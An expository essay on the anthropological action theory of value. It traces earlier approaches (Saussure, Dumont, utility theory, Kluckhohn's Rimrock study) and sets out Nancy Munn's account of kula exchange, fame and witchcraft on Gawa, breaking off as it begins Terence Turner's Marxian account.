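# Value as the importance of actions: Munn, Turner and Graeber against the idea that values are inner preferences

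## Three meanings of value, and the theories that came first (1922 to the 1960s)

The action theory of value is an account in social and cultural anthropology of what people care about and how it comes to matter to them. It holds that people value actions. The money, shells, titles and speeches they seem to want carry the value of what somebody did, and an action has that value only so far as other people recognise it as part of some larger whole. Nancy Munn developed the idea from fieldwork on the Melanesian island of Gawa. Terence Turner reached it by studying the Kayapo of central Brazil and Marx's theory of value, and David Graeber combined their work into a general account in *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value* (2001).

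Munn, Turner and Graeber all wrote against the more familiar view that values are preferences inside individuals. On this view, each person privately ranks possible outcomes, and the ranking explains what they choose. Most economists work with some version of it, as do many psychologists and most researchers who try to build AI systems that learn what people want. By the end of the 1960s, anthropologists had already looked for a theory of value in people's stated ideals, in the economists' model of the maximizing individual, and in the linguists' account of meaning. The problems they ran into explain much of what the three later did differently.

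### One word, three uses

Graeber began by observing that social scientists use "value" in three senses that look unrelated. Economic value is how much people want an object, measured by what they will give up to get it, such as the dollars they will pay for a house. Values, usually in the plural, are ideas about what is good, proper or worth wanting, such as family values. The linguistic sense goes back to Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss founder of structural linguistics, for whom the value of a word is its contrast with the other words of the same language. The value of "red" is its contrast with "blue", "yellow", "brown" and the other colour words. If another language has no separate word for brown, its speakers may well describe trees with the word that a dictionary translates as "red", and that word then has a different value from the English word "red".

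Anthropologists who write "value" in the singular tend to imply that the word's different senses are related, so that the meaning of a word, the meaning of a life and the price of a refrigerator have something in common. A sceptic can answer that anything common to all three must be too vague to be worth stating. Graeber replied that, in the history of anthropology, scholars who tried to build a theory on one sense alone almost always got stuck on questions that belonged to the others.

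The British anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard had made one early attempt to connect them. In 1940 he described how the Nuer, a cattle-keeping people of the Upper Nile, use the word *cieng*, "home". Depending on who is speaking to whom, it can mean a house, a village, a territory or, in conversation with a foreigner, the whole of Nuerland. People also defend their home, so what the word covers at a given moment helps to determine who is a friend and who is an enemy in a feud. Evans-Pritchard called *cieng* a value in both the linguistic and the political sense. Graeber thought this was a fascinating start that was never developed.

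The anthropologists who took up linguistic value seriously instead followed Saussure, who compared words to coins. A five-franc piece can be exchanged for something unlike it, such as a loaf of bread, or compared with something like it, such as a one-franc piece. In the same way, he wrote, a word can be exchanged for an idea or compared with other words. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins later proposed this passage as the basis for any future economic anthropology. In his view, people buy things because of their place in a code of meaningful differences. A turtleneck under a jacket, for example, means what it does because the wearer could have put on a shirt and tie, or a T-shirt.

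Graeber found the analogy strained, because nobody hands over a word and receives a concept the way a customer hands over coins and receives bread. His more damaging objection was that Saussure's contrasts can sort things into kinds but cannot explain why anyone prefers one kind to another or pays extra for it. Someone who remarks that bread costs five francs and a steak with chips costs twenty means that the steak is worth more, not that the two are different foods. Critics made the same complaint about structuralism, the movement that carried Saussure's method into anthropology and literary study. They said a structuralist could reveal a poem's hidden pattern without giving any clue whether the poem was good.

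Louis Dumont, a French anthropologist who wrote on the Indian caste system in 1966, tried to restore the ranking. He argued that any pair of opposed ideas has a superior member, which includes the inferior one. When someone holds out the right hand in greeting, that hand stands for the whole person, including the left hand. The settings of social life are also ranked. Brahmans stand above kings in religious matters, where the standard is purity, but must obey them in politics, where the standard is power. Brahmans still rank higher overall, because religion concerns humanity before the gods and so covers more than politics does.

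This is a real theory of value that joins ideals and social order in one scheme, but it leaves little role for the people who act, because every act already has its rank. Dumont denied that two opposed ideas could ever be equals, which Graeber thought plainly false. Dumont also held that the caste system could only persist or collapse, never change.

### Preference, utility and choice

The economic sense has a longer history. Graeber (2005), in *Value*, described it as a gradual move from the physical world into the mind. The mercantilists of early modern Europe located wealth in precious metals, the physiocrats in eighteenth-century France traced it to the land, and Adam Smith and David Ricardo traced it to labour. They all distinguished value from price, and took value to be the level around which a good's market price would tend to settle. Smith observed in 1776 that water is extremely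 useful but buys almost nothing, while diamonds have scarcely any use but buy a great deal.

In the 1870s, the founders of neoclassical economics resolved Smith's puzzle by asking what one more unit of a good is worth to a buyer. Water as a whole is worth more to us than all the world's diamonds, but most people already have plenty of it, so they will pay very little for one more litre. Price follows the worth of that extra unit. On this account, a thing's value is how much buyers will give up for it, and it exists, in Graeber's words, "only in the eye of the beholder".

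Economists called what a buyer gets out of a thing its utility. At first many of them thought of utility as something like a quantity of satisfaction, but in the 1930s they found that they did not need the quantity. If u(x) is the utility of an outcome x, the numbers describe a person's preferences as long as u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. For someone who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water, an economist could assign the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 2 and 1. Both sets describe the same preferences because only the order matters. The larger number for tea in the second set does not mean that she gets more pleasure from it.

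In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson went further, starting from what people buy rather than from a ranking in their heads. Economists came to call this approach revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she prefers the first. This inference requires her choices to be consistent. If she can afford both baskets on another day, she must not buy the one she passed over before. If she does, she has no stable ranking for the economist to recover.

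Revealed preference is attractive because the observer needs only a record of choices and prices, not access to anybody's mind. Economists could now rank what people want with some precision, but they left the question of why people want it to psychologists or, in many cases, considered it unanswerable. Graeber concluded that the founders of neoclassical economics had eliminated value from their subject, which overstates what they thought they were doing. Someone forecasting the price of coffee doesn't need to know what coffee means to the people who drink it. But people can also judge their own preferences and think some unworthy of them. A list of ranked choices leaves out these judgments, and the first large anthropological study of values began with them.

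### Kluckhohn and the Rimrock study

Clyde Kluckhohn (1905–1960) was a Harvard anthropologist who had known the Navajo since he was seventeen, when he fell ill during his first year at university and his family sent him to a ranch near Ramah, New Mexico. In the late 1940s he set out to remake anthropology as the comparative study of values, which he defined as "conceptions of the desirable" that influence the choices people make among possible courses of action. By "desirable" he meant what people think they ought to want, which can differ from what they do want. A man may want to drink his wages but believe that he ought to send them home. Kluckhohn wanted to study the belief, which is the man's value, rather than the desire.

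Kluckhohn's lecture *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization* (1958) shows how far this departs from the economists' picture. In it he quoted the psychologist E. L. Thorndike: "Values are functions of preferences." Thorndike meant that a thing has value only through the satisfaction or annoyance it gives some creature. Kluckhohn admired Thorndike's attention to consequences but did not accept this definition of value. He argued that psychologists already had enough words for what an organism is moved to do, and that "value" was a useful term only where behaviour is guided by a lasting standard, which may conflict with what the person wants at that moment.

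Kluckhohn still located values inside the individual, a view that later anthropologists rejected. Between stimulus and response he placed an "intervening variable" that no one can observe directly, made up of everything a person has absorbed from experience and culture. In his account, children learn standards from their parents and keep them. Although these values come from society, researchers have to look for them in individuals, through interviews, psychological tests and observation.

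The project also had a political purpose. In *Clyde Kluckhohn and the New Anthropology* (2009), the historian John Gilkeson traces it to wartime conferences at which American intellectuals looked for a basis for democracy that was neither church doctrine nor propaganda. Kluckhohn hoped that social scientists could find ultimate values by studying universal human needs and the different ways people meet them. By the 1950s he was saying that the Cold War was fundamentally a war between value systems, and that the West was on the defensive.

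He chose to run the test around Ramah, called Rimrock in the project's publications. Five communities farmed and herded there in the same dry landscape: Navajo, Zuni, Mormon, Spanish-speaking American and Texan. All had been influenced by the wider American culture, and all but the Texans, who arrived in the 1930s, had dealt with one another for two generations. So if they lived differently, the environment could not be the whole reason. *A Study of Values* (Scientific American, 1956) described the study to general readers as a search for connections between these people's values and their ways of life. Kluckhohn thought it was about as near to a controlled experiment as anthropology could come. The control was loose, since the communities also differed in history, religion and language, but the idea was sensible.

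The obvious way to study a community's values is to find the word its members keep returning to and work out what they mean by it. The Navajo at Rimrock spoke of something that translates as "harmony", the Texans of "success". Each term makes good sense in its own setting. They do not line up with one another, however, and lining them up was the point of the exercise. Kluckhohn therefore proposed a set of "value orientations", assumptions about human existence that mix ideas of what is desirable with beliefs about what the world is like. Every culture, he supposed, must answer the same basic questions:

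- Are human beings good or evil?
- Should people live in harmony with nature, master it or submit to it?
- Does a person owe loyalty above all to himself, to a group or to other individuals?
- Should people look mainly to the future, the present or the past?

Answers to these questions can be compared in a table, but the researchers could not use the table to explain daily life in Rimrock. Knowing that a community believes in mastering nature, or in living in harmony with it, does not tell anyone which crop a family will plant or whom a son may marry, which are the kinds of things fieldworkers record. According to Graeber, the team had trouble even connecting the orientations with particular values such as harmony and success. Kluckhohn had defined values as influencing choices, but his scheme did not explain how they do so.

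In the 1958 lecture Kluckhohn called it "comparatively simple" to establish the standards that people state, but "less easy" to describe the paths of behaviour that follow from them. He maintained that the project had proved such descriptions possible.

Graeber wrote that almost everyone involved thought the study had failed, that the fieldworkers could hardly develop common terms when they wrote up their results, and that Kluckhohn spent his last years in frustration. His account of the research needs some correction. He wrote that Kluckhohn sent out five students, one to each community, and stayed at Harvard to run a seminar. Gilkeson counts about forty researchers from seven disciplines, at Harvard and nine other institutions, who worked between 1949 and 1954 on $200,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation. The obituary by Kluckhohn's Harvard colleagues Parsons and Vogt (1962), *Clyde Kay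 Maben Kluckhohn 1905-1960*, gives 37 field workers and the years 1949 to 1953. Kluckhohn also went on working in the field himself, among the Ramah Navajo, until he died.

The evidence for Graeber's verdict that the project failed is mixed. In their obituary of Kluckhohn, Parsons and Vogt called the resulting papers and monographs "impressive" and mentioned no failure. But Evon Vogt had worked on the project, and he was unlikely to admit a failure in an obituary. Gilkeson, who had no stake in the matter, reports more than sixty books and articles but agrees with Graeber on the main point. The project aimed for a unified theory and a common set of methods for studying values, and it produced neither. None of these accounts establishes Graeber's claim about how the participants felt. The study came out "without conclusions", as Graeber put it, partly because Kluckhohn died of a heart attack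 in July 1960, before writing the summary volumes.

Later commentators, including Dumont, blamed the project's failure on its lack of a theory of structure. Kluckhohn wanted to compare systems of ideas but had no model of how ideas form a system. He may have partly agreed, since in his last years he turned to linguistics and looked for basic units of culture that researchers could compare across societies, as linguists compare the sounds that languages use to tell words apart. This probably would not have rescued the project. A better account of how ideals fit together might have let him compare Navajo harmony with Texan success more systematically, but it would not have helped him explain how an ideal leads someone to plant a field. Structuralists had such an account in the 1960s, and they explained choice and action least well.

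### The gardener, the gift and the maximizing individual

Economists don't have to explain how values lead to action, because they start from individual choices. They usually assume that people know fairly well what they want and try to get as much of it as they can with the least effort and sacrifice. Society is then the result of many people doing this at once. Anthropologists have repeatedly borrowed this model, partly because it seems to provide the link between what people value and what they do that Kluckhohn's scheme lacked.

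In *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922), his book on the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea, Bronislaw Malinowski attacked the textbook figure of "Primitive Economic Man", who pursues his own interest by the shortest route, and thought he had refuted it. Trobriand men do not economise on labour when they grow yams. They put enormous energy into making their gardens tidy and handsome, which adds nothing to the food supply, because a garden shows how much work a man can do. Graeber, summarising the book, adds that half the harvest rotted because there was nobody to eat it.

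Malinowski estimated that a gardener also gives away about three quarters of his crop, partly to the chief as tribute and partly to the family of his sister or mother, as their due. His own household eats yams that his wife's brothers have grown, and his sister's household does not feed him in return. So he works harder than he needs to on a crop that is mostly for other people, and lives on the work of men to whom he gave nothing.

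This case refutes the idea that all people work as little as possible for as much food as possible. But a more flexible economist can answer that the gardener is maximizing renown. The same answer works for the potlatch, the gift-giving ceremony of the Pacific Northwest, and for any other contest to give away the most.

Graeber thought this answer was circular, and he showed why with a short imaginary dialogue. Why does someone who wants to maximize his gains give things away? Because he is maximizing his prestige. Why then do people give anonymously, when they can gain no prestige? Because they are maximizing their sense of self-worth, or the good feeling that giving brings. The questions can go on forever, because there will always be something for the giver to maximize. But a theory that fits every possible act predicts nothing. In Graeber's view, all that remains is the unargued assumption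 that nobody ever acts mainly out of concern for somebody else, an attitude he noted is ordinarily called cynicism.

He had another objection, which bears more directly on where value is. Saying that a man chooses between more money and more prestige treats prestige as an item he could own, like a jar of spaghetti sauce. Prestige is an attitude other people hold, so a man cannot store it or use it up, and he loses it if they change their minds. Graeber added that ownership works in much the same way, since buying a car means buying everyone else's recognition that they may not drive it. That relation between the owner and the rest of the world is spread so widely that people easily mistake it for a property of the car.

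In the 1960s the dispute became a quarrel between two schools. The Substantivists followed Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian-born economic historian, who held that the tools of economics suit only societies with a market of the modern kind. Elsewhere, he argued, people feed and house themselves through kinship, politics and religion, and an analyst has to study how each society does it. The Formalists, anthropologists such as Robbins Burling and Scott Cook who sided with the economists, replied that economics studies how people choose between different uses of scarce means, and that people make such choices everywhere. They answered the charge of circularity by saying that every theory has to make assumptions, in their case about human nature, and should be judged by its results.

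Their reply is strong when applied to the gift. Economists use the idea that people always maximize something to build theories, rather than testing the idea itself, and each theory has to name its goal before the evidence comes in. If an economist proposes that donors give for prestige, donors should give less when no one will find out. If they give just as much, the proposal is wrong. The economist may then propose self-regard instead, but that is a new theory and needs its own prediction. The argument in Graeber's dialogue is circular only because the economist is allowed to change the goal after each awkward case. Revealed preference limits him further, since a person whose choices contradict one another is not maximizing anything stable, whatever the goal. The dialogue refutes the claim that maximizing explains all behaviour, but it does not refute particular models whose goals are fixed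 in advance.

Graeber conceded that the Formalists could sometimes predict what individuals in other cultures would do, but said they could not predict the values that moved those individuals or the shape of the society as a whole. The most ambitious attempt to go further came from the Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth. In his Transactionalism of 1966, he tried to show how people's strategies for getting what they value add up to social forms. Graeber doubted that anyone would learn much even if this succeeded. One might well derive the clan system of Baluchistan from a suitable list of values, such as food, sex, prestige and escape from hell, but the derivation need not resemble anything that happened there.

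This seems a little unfair to Barth, since a derivation of that kind would at least show that the list was sufficient. But it would not explain where the list comes from. The Substantivists did no better. They described how whole societies distribute goods and added several new types to the catalogue, but they could say little about why any particular person would go along. The Formalists could explain that, but only if they already knew what the person wanted.

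A Formalist could build a respectable model of the Trobriand gardener by assuming that his renown rises with the size and beauty of the harvest he gives to his sister's household, and that his labour is a burden to him. The model might well predict his behaviour correctly, for example that he works harder on the plots his neighbours walk past. But it would treat renown as one more good that he consumes, although renown consists of what his neighbours think of him. The Formalist would also have had to learn from the Trobrianders whose opinion counts and why they judge him by his yams.

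## Nancy Munn on Gawa: acts that extend a person's reach (1977 to 1986)

Trobriand gardeners grow fine yams to win the good opinion of people who live nearby. Men on the smaller islands to the east also want their names known in places they may never visit. Nancy Munn (1931–2020), an American anthropologist who taught at the University of Chicago, based a theory of value on how they seek this wider fame. She wrote first about canoes in *The Spatiotemporal Transformations of Gawa Canoes* (1977), then about shell exchange in *Gawan Kula* (1983). She brought the argument together in *The Fame of Gawa* (1986), a book that grew out of lectures she gave in 1976.

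### Gawa and the kula

Gawa is a small coral island off the south-east coast of mainland Papua New Guinea, between the Trobriands and the larger island of Muyuw. About five hundred people lived there in the 1970s, and they lived mainly on food they grew themselves. Munn first went in 1973 and made her last visits in the early 1980s, so she could follow the same people for most of a decade. Gawans trace descent through women. They have no hereditary chiefs like those of the Trobriands. Some men have far more influence than others, but nobody can order another adult about.

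Gawans take part in the kula, an exchange that links a ring of islands several hundred kilometres around. Malinowski described it in *Argonauts*, and it has been a standard case in economic anthropology ever since. Men sail to other islands to obtain broad white armshells cut from cone shells and long necklaces of red shell discs. Necklaces travel clockwise round the ring and armshells travel anticlockwise, so a Gawan gets armshells from partners to the east and passes them to partners in the west, and necklaces go the other way.

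Partnerships should last for life. When a man gives his partner a necklace, the partner owes him an armshell of equal standing, but the partner decides when to hand it over, and neither may haggle. Nobody holds an ordinary kula shell for good. Malinowski compared the shells to sporting trophies, which a winner keeps for a while for the sake of having won them. The finest shells have names, and men can recite who has held them. Several men usually want the same famous shell, and its holder chooses among them, so they court him with food, small gifts, talk and magic. Islanders use the word "road" for a line of partners along which shells regularly pass.

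### What an act adds

Munn defined the value of an act as its power to extend what she called intersubjective spacetime.

A person's relations with others extend through space, to the furthest place where somebody would take him in, and through time, until those people forget him or die. People create this extent by acting, whereas the distance between two points on a map exists before anybody acts. The water between Gawa and the next island is equally wide for every sailor, but only a man with a partner there has somewhere to eat when he lands, and he has that partner because of what the two of them, or their fathers and uncles, did in the past. "Intersubjective" means that this space and time lie between persons, who must each act to maintain them.

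Munn defines the value of an act by how far it extends a person's relations across space and time. An act that ties a man to a family three islands away for the rest of his life has more value than one that affects only him for an hour. An act has negative value if it cuts short existing relations. Acts also change the person who does them, since a man whose acts reach far becomes someone whom distant people know and want to deal with.

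Munn therefore looked for an act's value in what happens between a man and other people, which he cannot bring about alone, however strongly he wants it.

Munn's scale has no unit. One act clearly ranks above another when it goes further in every respect, as a shell sent round the ring goes further than a meal shared next door. But the scale can't rank a close friendship with one neighbour against a slight acquaintance with ten strangers, because her definition doesn't specify how to weigh distance against time. Gawans settle such cases by what they praise and blame, so an analyst has to learn the answer from them.

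### From a meal to a name

If a Gawan man eats a basket of yams himself, their effects stay within his body. He is full, and someone who has eaten heavily wants to lie down. Nobody elsewhere has any reason to think of him. Gawans speak of eating this way with some distaste, and adults warn children against eating too much. Munn put it at the low end of her scale because the man has eaten food he could have used to start a relationship with someone else.

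A man on Gawa can serve his yams to a visitor from another island instead of eating them himself. The visitor goes home remembering who fed him, and he owes his host a meal and a place to sleep when the host comes to his island. That memory may last for years after the meal. Munn called giving food away "a spatiotemporally extending process".

The next step takes longer. A visitor who has eaten well at the same house over several years is a likely kula partner. When he obtains a shell that other men also want, he has a reason to give it to the man who fed him. But the visitor decides who gets it, and every host knows that hospitality does not guarantee him the shell.

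Suppose the armshell does come to the Gawan. He keeps it for a time, and people hear that he has it. Then he must give it to a partner further west, who passes it on to another man. Those who receive the shell learn who held it before them, so when it is several islands away, men who have never met the Gawan know that he once had it. If he had kept it, the shell's story would have ended with him on Gawa.

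The same elements go into a Trobriander's renown. In *Baloma*, a chapter based on fieldwork in the Trobriands over sixteen years from 2006, Mosko says that a man's kula fame depends on how many shells he has handled, how highly people rank them, the standing of his magic, and the hospitality he and his wife have shown his partners. He cannot entertain visitors by himself, since women do much of the gardening and cooking, but the name that travels with the shell is usually his.

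An economist could describe all this as investment, in which a man gives yams and gets a shell in return. That description would predict a good deal, for example that hosts will feed a visitor with a famous shell better than a visitor with none. The return is unusual, though, because the man must give the shell away too and is left only with renown. Munn could also explain why feeding a stranger brings more renown than feeding oneself, which the Formalists had to take as given.

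### The canoe

Gawans apply the same reasoning to the large outrigger canoes in which people sail the kula. They build more of these than they keep. Each canoe begins as a heavy tree rooted in the land of a particular kin group. The men of the group fell it, hollow it out and shape it over many months, and they feed the people who help them. The canoe they make is light and fast, and they carve, paint and decorate it much as a young man adorns himself for a voyage.

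The group then gives the canoe to the husband of one of its women. From there it goes to partners overseas, who send shells in return. Some of these shells are a special kind that a man owns outright and can use to open a new exchange whenever he likes.

Munn's 1977 paper followed these conversions from start to finish. Gardeners grow yams, the yams feed canoe builders, the canoe brings in shells, and the shells spread names. At each stage people exchange something for a thing that can travel further or last longer. Yams rot within the year, a canoe crosses the sea but wears out, and a shell outlives everyone who handles it. Mosko also names durability and ease of transport as what sets kula shells apart from other wealth in the region. Gawans have to part with what they have made to get from one stage to the next. A canoe that stayed at home would be useful to its builders, but it would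 not bring back shells, and no stranger would sail in it and know who had made it.

### Heavy and light

Gawans talk about whether a person is heavy or light, slow or quick, dull or bright, rather than about spacetime, and Munn argued that in noticing these qualities they perceive value. Someone who is ill or has eaten too much is heavy and slow. A man ready for a kula voyage has washed, oiled his skin and put on ornaments, and he looks bright and moves easily. Munn called such a quality a qualisign, a term from the American philosopher Charles Peirce for a quality that works as a sign. Other people can see lightness in a man or a canoe and take it as a sign that he or it is fit to go out and meet strangers.

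Whether Gawans value lightness or heaviness in a thing depends on what they hope it will do next. They want a canoe to be light but a garden to be heavy, and they use stones in their garden magic so that the crop will share the stones' weight and stay where it is. Food has to remain on the island for a time if there is to be enough for guests.

Because the same contrasts recur in meals, bodies, gardens and voyages, Munn proposed that Gawans understand complicated acts through patterns they know from simple ones. She called these patterns value templates. The most basic is the contrast between eating food and giving it away. Children learn it at meals, long before they can follow a kula road, and later meet it again in keeping a shell or passing it on, and in keeping a canoe or sending it overseas.

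Value templates connect ideals to acts, which Kluckhohn's researchers at Rimrock failed to do. Gawans call someone "generous" or "greedy" for what that person did with particular yams, so Munn did not have to work out afterwards how the ideal leads to the act.

### Fame

Fame begins when someone who was not there hears that two men have exchanged a shell. Munn described fame as the part of a person that circulates, because his name travels in other people's talk while he stays at home. Without fame, a man's success would end with the exchange, and only the people directly involved would know of it. The distant people who hear of him are the audience whose opinion matters to him, though he will never meet most of them. He learns that he has an audience when a visitor says he has heard of him.

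The shell is a token of value, an object through which people show and compare what they have done. Munn pointed out in 1983 that men decide which shells rank high, by competing for them and talking about them, but that a man without shells cannot show that he ranks high himself. This makes it easy to mistake the shell for the source of his importance, an error that Graeber, following Marx, called fetishism.

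Gawa as a whole also has a reputation on other islands, because visitors go home and say whether people there feed their guests well. Munn argued that Gawans rely on this fame to assure themselves that their own community is in good order. A full yam house does not show whether people live well together, so visitors who want to come back are better evidence.

### The witch

Gawans blame witches for much of the illness and death on the island. They believe that witches go about unseen and feed on other people, usually out of envy when someone has plenty and does not share it. In Munn's analysis, the witch does the reverse of what a good host does. The host gives food openly to people from far away, who go home and speak well of him, while the witch takes in secret and consumes members of the witch's own community.

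Witchcraft is worse than eating one's own yams. A man who eats his own yams misses relations he might have made, but leaves everyone else much as they were. A witch's victim loses the use of partners and obligations he already has. He feels heavy and lies in his house, unable to garden, cook for visitors or sail, and if he dies his partners must find somebody else. The news travels the way fame does. Visitors hear that people are dying on Gawa and tell others at home, and some of them hesitate to come back, so one hidden act can shrink the reach of the whole island.

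Munn could say this without believing in witches, because fear of witches and talk about them affected what Gawans did. An illness that no witch had caused could frighten visitors away just as well if they believed one had.

Gawans cannot stop witches by force, because they rarely know for certain who the witches are and they believe that no adult may overrule another's will. Instead, they hold meetings where respected speakers, without naming anyone, urge the witches to stop and remind the gathering what people on other islands will say about Gawa. Like a man who wants a shell, a speaker has to change the mind of someone he cannot command, but his task is harder because he does not know which listener that is. If the patient recovers, people may conclude that the witch listened, but if the patient dies, they cannot tell whether the speech was poor or the witch was stubborn.

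Witchcraft also brings out a conflict in what Gawans want. They regard adults as equals and think that anyone who has more than others ought to give some of it away. But there are few shells of the highest rank, and a man who obtains one has beaten his rivals to it. Other Gawans need him to succeed, since the island's reputation abroad depends largely on men like him, but they also resent him. Fear of witches gives that resentment some force, so a man with a famous shell and a full yam house has good reason to be modest and generous. In that sense witches enforce equality, but they also violate it, because a person who can secretly kill anybody has more power than an equal should have.

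The kula eases the conflict between hierarchy and equality a little, because a man can become great in it only by giving things away. Munn still treated the conflict as a moral and political problem that Gawans continue to live with. Her account is stronger for including the witch, because a theory that described only hosts and voyagers would imply that Gawans all agree on what is worth doing and differ only in how well they do it. A man who feeds visitors from overseas may be neglecting a neighbour who thinks she had a better claim to the food, and she may complain about him to everyone she meets. His act has extended some relations and damaged others, and Munn's definition does not by itself give an observer a way to work out the net effect.

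### What the fieldwork can show

Munn's evidence comes from long fieldwork and consists of exchanges she watched, what Gawans told her about them, speeches, rites, and the way people build canoes and decorate their bodies. The strongest support for her reading is that the same contrasts appear in activities as different as boat-building and feeding a child. But she both collected the material and found the pattern in it, and a reader cannot tell how many acts would fail to fit, which is the main reason for caution. A tired man who eats his supper and goes to bed, for example, may not be thinking about his reach. Her evidence shows well how Gawans judge acts when they do judge them, as when they correct a child, criticise a rival or plead with a witch, but it is much weaker on how far such judgments govern what they do the rest of the time.

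Ethnographers of the neighbouring islands provide some check on Munn's findings. Frederick Damon, who worked on Muyuw, refers to her "classic account of Gawa" in *Trees, Knots, and Outriggers*, where he recalls that studying Muyuw's plants unexpectedly taught him a great deal about the same canoes. Mosko cites both Munn and Damon for the view that fame in this region is the spread of a person's name through space and time. He also describes Trobriand spells meant to make slow things fast, dirty things clean and greedy people generous, which are close to the contrasts Munn found on Gawa. These similarities make it less likely that she invented the pattern, but they do not show that people on every island rank acts as Gawans do.

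### Spirits in the kula

Munn's chain from a meal to a name runs through living people. On the Trobriands, according to Mosko, the dead take part as well.

Trobriand spells call on the *baloma*, the spirits of the dead, but Malinowski decided that the spirits only advised and looked on, and that the power of kula magic lay in the words. Mosko's informants told him the opposite. Among them was Pulayasi Daniel, the paramount chief at Omarakana, the village where Malinowski had worked. They said that a spell is an offering to the ancestors who once used it, and that the ancestors then bring about what the magician wants. Trobrianders call this exchange with the dead *bwekasa*, which Mosko translates as sacrificial reciprocity.

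An ordinary family meal is the clearest example. Cooking "kills" the food and makes it unfit for the living. The family sets the bowls aside for a moment and thinks about the blessings it has received from its ancestors, while the spirits consume an invisible inner part of the food and leave their saliva on it, which makes it fit to eat. Mosko's informants say that people would starve without the saliva and that the spirits would go hungry without the offerings.

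They explain a kula gift in the same way. The giver throws the shell to the ground, which kills his hold on it, as a sacrifice to his ancestors. Those ancestors put their sweat on the shell, giving it new life for the man who picks it up and for that man's ancestors. When the recipient gives it away, the first giver and his dead benefit again, because images of them are still attached to it. The dead also have their own kula in Tuma, the land of the spirits, along roads that match those of the living.

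Mosko extends Munn's account of fame. Trobriand chiefs control the highest-ranked shells and roads and own most of the strongest kula spells. Anyone who uses one of these spells must call on its dead former owners by name, so a chief's name joins the list when he dies. The lesser spells that commoners use require no such list. Mosko says that ancestors can live on in Tuma forever if the living remember them and make offerings to them. A neglected spirit grows weary, dies there and returns to earth as an unborn child. He found support in a report from the early 1970s, when some twenty Trobrianders read *Argonauts* and complained that Malinowski had failed to mention that men whose names the kula preserves escape the cycle of rebirth. If this is right, spirits need recognition from the living to go on existing, a stronger dependence than any Munn described.

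The family meal is harder to fit into Munn's scale. She put eating one's own food at the bottom because its effect stops in the eater's body. But a household that feeds its ancestors before eating keeps up a relation with people who died generations ago, and that relation may last longer than any visitor's memory of a good supper. A defender of Munn can answer that Gawans object to greed, which means eating and giving nothing to anyone, and that the witch stays at the bottom on either account. That seems right, but it means that an observer who sees a man eating at home cannot tell what the act is worth without knowing whom else the man believes he is feeding.

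Mosko's account also raises a question about what counts as recognition. Munn explained a partner's decision to release a shell by hospitality, persuasion and the impression a man makes. Mosko's Trobrianders would add that spirits had worked on the partner's mind. If there are no spirits, all recognition comes from living people, and those who act partly to be recognised by the dead never receive that part. Graeber later accepted that the larger whole in which an act has meaning may exist mainly in the imagination of the person who acts. This moves part of value back inside the individual's head, where Munn did not want it. She would not have to give up much, because a Trobriander does not invent his ancestors for himself. His relatives name the same spirits and make offerings to them, and they would notice if he stopped.

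Mosko's evidence also has limits. Much of it comes from the chief and other ritual authorities in one part of the Trobriands, and chiefs benefit from a belief that makes great chiefs immortal. In 2020 Sergio Jarillo and colleagues argued from a survey that Trobrianders do not believe in rebirth at all, partly on the ground that a spirit who had been reborn could not answer a magician's call. Mosko replied that reborn spirits are ones the living have forgotten, and magicians do not call on them.

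Mosko has less evidence for the rest of the kula ring. His Omarakana informants insist that people sacrifice in this way in every kula community where spells address local spirits, and Malinowski reported that the people of Dobu, to the south, offered their new shells to the ancestors when they came home. But Mosko also says that the other kula islanders do not share the belief in rebirth, so not all Trobriand ideas about the dead hold across the region. Extending the argument about the family meal to Gawa would require asking Gawan cooks whom they feed first.

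## Terence Turner on the Kayapo: the making of people as the work that creates value (1979 to 2017)

Munn judged the value of an act by how far it extends a person's relations with others, while Terence Turner, who also taught at the University of Chicago, judged it by the share of a society's work that goes into it. Turner took this idea from Karl Marx and applied it to the Kayapo of the Brazilian Amazon, whom he first visited in 1962 and revisited almost every year until 2014.

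Turner disliked publishing. According to Graeber, who was his student, he withdrew his first book, a study of a Kayapo myth, as soon as Chicago gave him tenure. His main essay on value, written in 1984, circulated as photocopies. After his death, Jane Fajans, his wife and a fellow anthropologist, edited the withdrawn book and some later papers into Turner's *The Fire of the Jaguar* (2017). Graeber says in the foreword that he wrote his own book on value partly in the hope that Turner would think he had got it all wrong and publish a reply. Turner never published one, so most readers met the theory in the chapter that Graeber reissued as *Value as the Importance of Actions* (2005), which gives what he called his "own idiosyncratic version". Turner's own short statement is *The Beautiful and the Common* (2003), and the two accounts differ on some important points.

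### Value as a share of a society's work

Marx's theory of value differs from Ricardo's, though people often confuse the two. Ricardo held that one could in principle work out a commodity's value by adding up the hours that went into making it. Marx thought this missed what is peculiar to capitalism, which is that people sell their ability to work. A baker who hires an assistant for the day buys eight hours of the assistant's time and tells him what to do with it, rather than paying him by the loaf.

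Where most people sell their labour like this, one can compare any kind of work with any other, and so ask what share of a society's total labour went into a particular thing. For Marx, that share is the thing's value. Graeber explains this with an imaginary pie chart. If Americans spent 16 percent of their national product on cars and 0.2 percent on the fine arts, we could take this as a measure of how much each matters to them. Marx's version would divide up labour instead of dollars, and a single car would be a tiny slice. Graeber suggests reading "value" as something like "importance".

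On this reading, Marx was not offering a theory of prices, so a car that sells for more than its share of labour is not evidence against him. Economists have mostly judged his theory by how well it explains prices, and rejected it. Turner needed only the idea that a piece of work has value as part of the work of a whole society, not an explanation of prices.

To count hours of labour, employers need clocks, time cards and paydays, and everyone needs some idea of how hard a person normally works. Marx measured a product's value by the time it takes to make at the normal pace, which he called "socially necessary labour time", so a slow tailor's coat is worth no more than a quick one's. Much work falls outside this system, such as bringing up one's own children.

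Turner also adopted Marx's idea of a surplus. A hired worker can usually produce more in a day than it costs to support him, and his employer keeps the difference. If he works eight hours and covers his wages in five, the other three are surplus. Marx measures both wages and surplus in labour time, so he can subtract one from the other.

Economists describe money as a measure, which people use to compare steak and bread, and as a medium, which they use to buy them. Marx added that for people who work for money, getting it is the purpose of working. Someone may spend the week packing talcum powder she has no use for in order to get paid on Friday. Her wage represents the importance of her work and is also her reason for doing it. Turner looked for things in other societies that both represent work and motivate people to do it.

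### What people work at

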